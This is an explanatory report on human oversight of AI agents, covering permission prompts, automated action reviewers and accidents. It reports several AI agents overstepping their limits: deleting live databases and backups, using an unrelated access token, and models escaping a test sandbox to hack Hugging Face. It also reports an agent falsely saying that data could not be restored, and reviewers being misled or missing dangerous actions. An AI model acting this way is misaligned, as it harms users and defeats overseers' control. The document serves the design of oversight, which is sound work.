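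These rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. These systems include AI used in critical infrastructure. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Article 14. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the rules start in 2028 for some other high-risk systems.

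A company could give its staff every power on this list and still have poor oversight. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could read, test and change the code, and they knew that the automatic check was incomplete, but they still missed most of the hidden defects. Staying alert to automation bias may be especially hard, because participants were almost as confident in the second round as in the first, even after seeing their earlier mistakes. Measuring how many planted errors a reviewer catches would test more directly whether oversight is effective.

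Live approval isn't practical for some systems. *Regulating AI Agents* points to agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when they interact with other agents. As with driverless cars, people then have to do more of their supervision in advance. But testing language models has become less dependable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. An owner who removes the reviewer therefore needs limits that hold even if the model behaves differently in use than in testing.

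## How developers and users decide what an agent may do

Developers set most of an agent's limits when they build it. Users then widen or narrow those limits, often by answering the agent's requests for permission. Interviews and surveys cover what both groups say about these decisions, and usage records show some of what users actually do.

### What developers worry about

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers about agents they had built for users. The developers worked on different products, most often in customer support and IT, and all had tried to reduce their agents' risks.

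Developers first talked about risks that had come up in their work. Each then ranked five risks that Lee and colleagues had picked at random from those the developer considered relevant. Finally, each drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and the developer adds controls to both sides. If the risk is that an agent deletes the wrong database, a confirmation step goes with the causes because it can prevent the deletion, and a backup goes with the consequences because it limits the damage.

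The most common worry, raised by 19 of 35 developers, was that the agent would get things wrong, especially when errors build up over many steps. Sixteen developers mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of company secrets or personal data. Eight worried that the agent would break its own rules, which developers usually write as instructions in a prompt. A security team caught one developer's IT agent "trying to find and delete root folder", which contains every file on the computer.

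When developers explained their rankings, they mostly talked about the success of the product:

| Reason for giving a risk priority | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| It would make the agent's work worse | 14 |
| It would put users off | 13 |
| It could cause a serious failure in live use | 12 |
| It could break the law or a regulation | 11 |
| Clients or current business goals made it urgent | 9 |

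Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put product and business risks ahead of wider harms such as job losses and invasions of privacy. The two kinds of risk overlap, since a failure that hurts a customer or breaks the law is also bad for business. They probably overlap less when the people harmed aren't customers, because the company may never have to pay for that harm.

Some developers also gave higher priority to risks they didn't know how to reduce, and lower priority to risks that looked easy to fix. An easy fix is usually a reason to deal with a risk first, so these developers could leave out simple protections.

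Even developers who wanted to reduce a risk faced obstacles. Twenty-two said controls added engineering work, and 15 said a risk came from another team's component or fell outside their own job. One said if the agent's behavior wasn't reproducible, that was "basically the organization's responsibility".

### Controls that make an agent less useful

Many of the controls worked by taking away some of the freedom that made the agent useful:

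| What developers restricted | Developers, out of 35 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 15 | The agent follows a fixed workflow |
| The agent's environment | 8 | Each tool has one narrow purpose |
| Autonomy | 7 | The user confirms before the agent deletes a policy |
| Complexity of goals | 5 | The agent gets only easier problems |

Developers restricted autonomy and goal complexity least often of the four properties, although Lee and colleagues single out those two in their summary. Twice as many developers restricted adaptability as autonomy. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own search queries. The agent handled more kinds of questions but gave less repeatable results. It now runs a "predefined workflow", which makes it more like the fixed program in the cooling plant.

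Other controls burden the user less. Fourteen developers checked whether the agent had completed its actions correctly, and 14 used ordinary engineering practices such as backups, monitoring and code review. One developer prevented the agent from using a confidential sales database together with Google Search, which blocks a leak while keeping both tools available. Another added checks partway through long tasks so users didn't wait an hour to find out that the agent was taking the wrong approach.

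Safety controls can make an agent less useful, but some do so more than others. Twelve of the 35 developers described a conflict between reducing risk and maintaining the agent's performance. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many teams use a second language model to check the first, and it can also make mistakes. Ten developers said they had trouble assessing risks, sometimes because nobody could say what a correct answer would be.

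All of this comes from developers at one company who already had experience with agent risks, so developers elsewhere may do less. Three of the researchers who analyzed the interviews also worked at IBM, although they developed the categories with colleagues who didn't. The counts include only people who brought up a topic, so a developer who never mentioned human approval may still use it. With 35 people, the difference between 7 and 5 means very little. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether any of the controls worked.

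### What users say they will approve

Once an agent is running, its user often has to decide about single actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more. The 107 who went on to the questions about permissions gave these answers:

| Response | Request or condition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to allow | Read-only access | 98% |
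| More likely to allow | The agent is in a controlled or isolated environment | 82% |
| More likely to allow | The access has clear bounds | 81% |
| More likely to allow | The user trusts the tool or its maker | 57% |
| Less likely to allow | Deleting files | 69% |
| Less likely to allow | The request doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Would never allow | Access to email or other personal information | 59% |
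| Would never allow | Administrator access | 56% |

Users therefore consider much the same factors as those in the formal rules for acting and asking, namely how likely an action is to be wrong and how much harm it could do. They also care whether they can undo it. One interviewee who was wary of deletions kept backups and used Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, so that they could recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a permission request should show whether the user can reverse the action and how.

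An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do something the user didn't want. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent stayed within its action space but exceeded the authority the user meant to give it.

Refusing a request can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and tried a different method. He couldn't tell whether the new method respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to say whether they are ruling out one action or a whole approach. An agent that may not open a password file might reasonably look for a way to do the job without a password, but it should not look for another copy of the password.

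#### Trust and fatigue

Only 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while about a third skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

Users have good reason to check an agent less closely after it has done a job well many times, but they may also do so because they are tired or in a hurry. A record of approvals looks the same in both cases. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against tools that treat repeated approval as a lasting preference and start approving similar actions on the user's behalf.

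Writing rules in advance doesn't fully solve this problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote themselves blocked fewer overreaching actions than case-by-case review by either a person or a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them.

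The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports from volunteers, many of whom came from the researchers' contacts and online forums. Respondents may also have overestimated how well they understood their agents. Seventy-three percent said they fully understood what their agents do, but 63% of the same group sometimes doubted agents' claims about what they were doing.

### What usage records show

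Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who had connected their own software to its Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending an email. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

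Claude classified each call by whether a person was involved and scored the risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, using the surrounding instructions and conversation as context. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading customers' data, so they checked Claude's labels and scores against internal data where they could. Claude sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when none was involved, so Anthropic treats the figure for human involvement as an upper bound. But customers may also review an agent's work in their own systems, where Anthropic can't see those reviews.

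The risk scores are better for comparing actions than for judging how dangerous any one action is. Cryptocurrency trading by autonomous agents got an average score of 2.2, which seems low for something that can lose a lot of money. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real or part of a test.

The 0.8% of tool calls that were irreversible amount to about 8,000 actions in the sample. If these were spread evenly, a job with 50 tool calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, where owners most need a safeguard. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test and undo changes, so the irreversible share may be higher in other fields.

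People were less involved in harder work. Claude detected a human in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

#### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic has more detailed records for Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks before it runs a command or changes a file. New users had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

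Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users still oversee agents, but in a different way. Instead of approving each action, they step in when something goes wrong, moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". This is plausible, and 69% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' later survey said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. But 40% said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring.

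The rise in interruptions is also weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users who approve each action can reject it at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt.

Experience may not explain the whole change. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February 2026 study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

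Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It usually asked for guidance rather than permission. It offered the user a choice of approaches in 35% of these stops and asked for approval or confirmation in only 11%. Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. It has an interest in this conclusion because such a rule would make its own product less convenient, but the evidence on tired reviewers independently supports it.

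### Software that approves actions

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so most prompts interrupt someone for no benefit. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Several companies now let a second AI model answer many of these requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, it works like this:

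1. The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can check those changes in the version history.
2. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to the reviewing model. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
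3. The reviewing model makes a quick yes-or-no decision. If it flags the action, it considers the case again with more careful reasoning.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and has to find a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and ask the user. If no user is available, the program ends.

Anthropic gives examples of what the reviewer should block. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete the shared copies too. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. The reviewer should also stop an agent that skips a safety check after failing it, or that searches for other access keys after a login error, since those keys may be meant for a different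 task.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works freely inside a sandbox but needs approval to act outside it. In the paper's typical sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

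The third system belongs to Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Its reviewing model can open files before it decides, because a command that runs a program may be safe or dangerous depending on what the program does. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that, in tests, the model sometimes allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times. The IBM developers worried about this kind of inconsistency. Gomes and McPeak used such cases to find and fix unclear instructions.

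| Tool | How often it blocks | How often it interrupts the user | Dangerous actions it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.4% of harmless actions | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | 17% of 52 real cases; 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks |
| Codex | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 3 times per 10,000 actions | 9.7% of artificial cases where the agent overreached |
| Cursor | About 4% of reviewed actions | At least once in 7% of chats | Not published |

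These figures all come from the companies that make the tools. They can't be used to rank the tools, because each company used its own test cases and measured different things.

#### How much the reviewer misses

The 17% error rate for Claude Code is probably the most informative, since it comes from actions that real agents attempted. With only 52 cases, however, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a model to notice too.

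In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the reviewing model wrongly allowed a dangerous action, the model had identified the danger but incorrectly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic could have caught more of the 52 cases by using the quick first decision alone, which misses only 6.6% of them but also blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second decision cuts these false alarms to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because users would go back to approving everything if the agent kept getting stuck.

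Whether a reviewer that catches most dangerous actions is good enough depends on what it replaces. Trębacz and colleagues found that users who get tired of prompts often turn off the restrictions entirely or write very broad exceptions. A sizable minority at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. The reviewer is a big improvement on that, but Anthropic says auto mode may be a step backward for people who carefully check each action.

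Review alone is not enough for very costly mistakes. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous and would cost $1 million. Without review, the expected loss is $100 per action. A reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions reduces this to $17, which is still far too much for most routine actions. The owner would also need a backup or a fixed limit.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the team's reviewing model into approving commands. The reviewing model also checks only actions that leave the sandbox, so it offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its actions. When Codex operates other apps on a computer, the user must still approve access to each app, according to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature.

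AI coding tools can leave most file changes unreviewed because a programmer can restore the old version. An industrial plant would need a different design because nobody can restore an overheated batch of chemicals. Joo and Kim's software layer, which checked every setpoint against fixed limits, is a better model for a plant, even though it blocked some reasonable commands.

#### Who turned it on

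Automated review is spreading quickly. By April 2026 it accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI. Cursor has made it the default for new users, so some people use it without having thought much about it.

In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Run mode not respected*, a user objected that approving a single command could switch every later session to automated review, because the approval prompt had a box already checked. The user had chosen to approve only one action but had given the agent much wider authority. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, conceded that the design wasn't clear enough about consent.

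### Written rules for granting autonomy

Some organizations want to settle these questions before an agent starts work. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard description of what an agent may do. Their working draft, from the AI benchmarking group MLCommons, sorts actions into 12 classes, mainly by how easily someone can undo them:

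| Class of action | Example | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Look up transactions | Not applicable |
| 2. Analyze | Calculate a score | Not applicable |
| 3. Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully |
| 4. Recommend | Suggest passing a case to a manager | Fully |
| 5. Write internally | Add a note to a case | Yes |
| 6. Commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| 7. Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
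| 8. Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly |
| 9. Move funds | Send a wire transfer | No |
| 10. File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| 11. Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it adds to other risks |
| 12. Delegate | Create another agent | It extends what the agent can do |

A bank would list the classes each agent may use and the ones it may not. It could then check each agent's actual permissions against these lists, which is easier than judging whether the agent is trustworthy in general. The lists also have to cover groups of agents. If one agent looks up an account, another prepares a payment and a third submits it, they can move money together even though none of them can do it alone.

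The scale fits the earlier distinction between autonomy and action space, but it understates the risk of letting an agent read data. The survey respondents seem to have judged this risk better. Nearly all were comfortable with read-only access in general, but 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data. Hsu and colleagues address this by recording data sensitivity separately.

The classes can also hide differences between actions of the same type. Closing a case may be easy to reverse at one bank and hard at another, so a bank would do better to test whether it can undo an action than to rely on the table.

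Hsu and colleagues also check a company's claim that a person approves the agent's actions. They look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they suggest planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings indicate. Planted errors are probably the best of these tests, because even a careful reviewer will rarely have reason to reject a very reliable agent's proposals.

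#### Earning autonomy

An international group of AI developers, researchers and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 set out the principle that an agent should start with more human approval, which its owner should relax only as the agent proves reliable. The remaining oversight should depend on how risky and sensitive an action is and how easily someone can reverse it.

ENEOS did roughly this when operators reviewed the AI's recommendations for six months before it took over the valves. Many Claude Code users seem to do it informally. Under the Singapore principle, though, the owner needs evidence of good performance before reducing oversight and can't do so just because the prompts have become annoying.

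By the 3/n rule, an agent that has completed 1,000 actions without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1 in 333. That may be good enough for adding notes to a case, but not for sending wire transfers. A clean record of drafting memos is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle payments, so an agent should probably have to earn autonomy separately for each class of action.

The owner also has to decide what happens to this record when the agent changes. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, an agent normally loses its earlier approval if it gets a new model that could behave differently or access to a more consequential class of action. This is safer than carrying the old record forward, but it could mean frequent retesting, since companies update their models often.

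#### Failing a task instead of breaking a rule

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

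Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft code is supposed to guide development from 2027. Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train a model, so there is no evidence of how well it works. Even a model trained on the code might not follow it, so an agent's owner would still need limits outside the model.

The rule addresses a weakness in asking for permission. An agent that gets credit only for finishing tasks has a reason to treat a refusal as an obstacle. But the automated reviewers described above depend on the agent trying again after a refusal, and Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. Microsoft's rule would block a lot of useful work if it banned all such attempts, and it would do little if an agent could call any workaround a safer alternative. As with the password file, the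 agent has to understand the reason for the refusal.

Failing a task can be dangerous when an agent controls a physical process. A coding agent that stops early usually leaves an unfinished program, but a controller that stops halfway through cooling a reactor could cause an accident. Its designers would have to make sure that when it fails, it returns the process to a fallback state instead of just ceasing to send commands.

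## Reports of accidents and failures

The trading losses at Knight Capital in 2012 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 are two of the best-documented cases of software acting on live systems without good limits or a usable fallback. Both involved ordinary software that followed rules engineers had written, so they aren't evidence of what kinds of mistakes learned systems make. They are still useful for judging AI, because most of the damage came from how much the software could do, how fast it acted and how little anyone could do in response, and an AI agent can have all three problems. Official investigators examined both cases, whereas most accounts of accidents with AI agents come from the people and companies involved.

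### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges without human approval. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had no automatic limit on the total financial risk the program could take on.

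In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still contained an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The function was designed to stop when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, and nobody had tested the function since. When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders had already been filled.

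In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen gave no alerts and didn't display the limits.

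Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair this one while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made things worse, because the old function then began running on those servers too.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the markets. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it released software, limited its trading and responded to emergencies. Knight could have done such a review after October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used test data in the live market by mistake. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

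### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which could tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' approval. Boeing first let MCAS move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speeds. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS could act again five seconds later. The limit therefore applied to each movement but not to the total, whereas Joo and Kim's safety layer limited both.

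MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On October 29, 2018, the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots pulled it back up more than 20 times before they lost control. The aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

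Boeing counted on the pilots to stop MCAS if it went wrong, and its safety analysis assumed that they would react in about four seconds. In 2020, a US House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The pilots on the Lion Air flight had to deal with these alarms while trying to counteract MCAS, which their manuals didn't describe.

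Pilots could stop MCAS from moving the stabilizer by switching off the power to the stabilizer's motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew did this on the same aircraft and landed safely, but they didn't mention it in the aircraft's log. The Ethiopian pilots also cut the power, which left them with only a hand wheel to move the stabilizer. By then they were flying too fast to turn it. When they apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

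Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and the US allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and never with more force than the pilots can overcome by pulling back. Pilots now also practice for such failures in a simulator. The redesign reduced MCAS's authority more than its autonomy, since it can still act without the pilots' approval.

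### Coding agents that deleted live data

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev described in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) how Claude Code deleted the online course platform he runs. He had asked the agent to help set up a new website and had let it use Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

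Terraform keeps a file that lists everything it has built. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform found nothing on record and started building everything again. He noticed, stopped it and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the duplicates with the originals. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the real course platform, and then had Terraform delete everything on the list. Whether the instruction did harm depended on the situation, as with the command to a machine with a light curtain.

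The episode took about an hour and destroyed two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Grigorev was watching and could have stopped the agent, since it announced that it would use Terraform's delete command because this was "cleaner and simpler". That sounded logical to him. He hadn't noticed that the agent had swapped the files, and without knowing this, reading its explanation carefully would probably not have helped him.

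Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. He blames himself for the accident. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself, which gives up much of the convenience of an agent. He also keeps backups that Terraform can't delete, and each night his software restores one to check that it works. These backups don't restrict the agent, and they would make a second deletion much less damaging.

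Jer Crane's company PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, lost its data in nine seconds that April. According to Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in a test environment. Its written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When some login details didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave full access to the company's hosting account. A single command deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

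Nobody could have stepped in that quickly, and Railway, the hosting company, carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The next day, people arrived to pick up rental cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payment records and emails.

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered all the data. Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict the token, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the agent could do much more than it was authorized to do, and the only safeguard against unauthorized actions was a written rule.

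Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion, so a customer can undo it. People who deleted data through Railway's website already had this protection, but software that sent commands directly did not. This limit seems to have almost no downside, because few jobs require immediate deletion.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because Joo and Kim found that agents can give false accounts of their own actions.

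False statements by an AI agent can mislead people who are trying to recover from a failure. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then said that nobody could restore an earlier version, but TechTarget reports that this was false. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Replit promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

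### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released could hack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and had left off the filters it uses in its products. It relied for safety on an isolated test environment, where the models could install software packages but had no direct access to the internet (OpenAI, 2026).

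The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. They also used accounts on four other services. The known damage was limited. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* cites Hugging Face as saying that the intruder accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, and that the company had found no changes to the public models.

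Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gives these dates, partly from unnamed sources:

- **Around July 9:** The agent tries to leave the test environment.
- **July 11 to 13:** It breaks into Hugging Face, which detects and stops it.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent hacked it.
- **July 18 to 19:** OpenAI's staff find signs of the escape in their logs.
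- **Around July 20:** The two companies discuss the hack for the first time. Hugging Face has already called the FBI.
- **July 21:** OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI said that the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them. Its technical report in August agreed on the main point, that the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The problem may have started much earlier. Researchers who reviewed the activity found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

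OpenAI's staff were in the best position to stop the agent, but the company it was attacking stopped it instead. People familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that it often runs several tests at once, and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, criticized OpenAI for apparently lacking monitoring that judged an agent's whole sequence of actions. Judging each action separately can miss a break-in, because many of its steps look harmless on their own.

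OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls, which slowed its research, and cut off its researchers' access to the unreleased model. It also promised stronger containment and monitoring during tests. At its request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis that covers only July 7 to 13. The analysis leaves out the activity in May and the week when OpenAI didn't know what had happened, so outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own report to understand the late detection.

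Other companies had similar problems that summer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' live systems without permission. Nobody detected one of the intrusions for months. Meta disclosed a breach by one of its models a few days after Anthropic's disclosure.

### Failed assumptions and missed warnings

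In all of these cases, people gave software authority based on an assumption that they hadn't tested well enough:

| Case | Assumption that failed | Duration | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Old code would stay switched off | 45 minutes | 97 emails and a smaller loss in 2011 |
| 737 MAX | Pilots would react in about four seconds | 12 and 6 minutes | The same fault on the previous Lion Air flight |
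| Grigorev | Backups would survive a deletion | About an hour | Terraform began rebuilding a system that already existed |
| PocketOS | The token could only manage web addresses | 9 seconds | None that Crane reports |
| OpenAI | The test environment would contain the models | About 5 days | Activity in May |

Most of the cases had a warning, but warnings are easier to recognize afterwards. Knight's came in a kind of email that its staff generally ignored, and the SEC's order doesn't say how many of these emails they got on days when nothing was wrong. An automatic stop would have been more reliable than expecting staff to read every email. If Knight had connected the account's $2 million limit to its trading program, occasional false alarms would have interrupted some trading, but the limit could have prevented nearly all of the $460 million loss.

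The accidents also differ in how reversible the damage was. No later correction could help the passengers on the two aircraft, and Knight was left with billions of dollars in shares it didn't want. Grigorev and Crane got their data back, but only because their hosting companies had copies that neither of them could see. Without those copies, the same actions by the agents would have caused permanent losses.

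Each organization had a person or process responsible for catching errors, at least on paper. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that was supposed to confirm that the firm's risk controls met the regulator's rule, but it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply. In the reviews behind the certificate, Knight had largely checked that its existing controls worked as intended, and had not considered what would happen if the trading program itself malfunctioned. The pilots supervising the 737 MAX's software were skilled and paying attention, but they had seconds to diagnose a program they didn't know about. Training Knight's staff to watch more closely might have helped a little, but Boeing had to change the software to fix the problem its pilots faced.

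### Whether the agents "went rogue"

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) argue that the many headlines saying OpenAI's agent had gone rogue misdescribed what happened. Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. They say that people who fear rogue AI imagine a system with general intelligence that still follows an instruction so literally that it never notices when the result is absurd. They see this as a contradiction, because a truly general intelligence would question the instruction. They think that language models can only continue a "plot" that somebody else has started, and that an AI that seems to rebel has reached the limits of its intelligence. They agree that such an AI can still be dangerous.

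This fits the deletions well. When the PocketOS agent ran into a login problem, it went ahead with a fix that a sensible employee would have questioned. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent had a goal of its own.

But the contradiction depends on how Archer and Suhendra define general intelligence. If it includes questioning one's own plans, a generally intelligent system can't be mindless. However, a system can do a lot of harm without general intelligence in that sense. It only needs enough skill to get past its limits, and OpenAI's models had that. The argument is a good reason to avoid the word "rogue", but it doesn't make a system with great skill and poor judgment any less likely.

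Another objection to the word "rogue" is that it shifts blame away from OpenAI. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards" and that the agent followed its instructions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, disagrees that the agent followed its instructions. He told Scientific American that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task, and that "rogue" is fair if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended.

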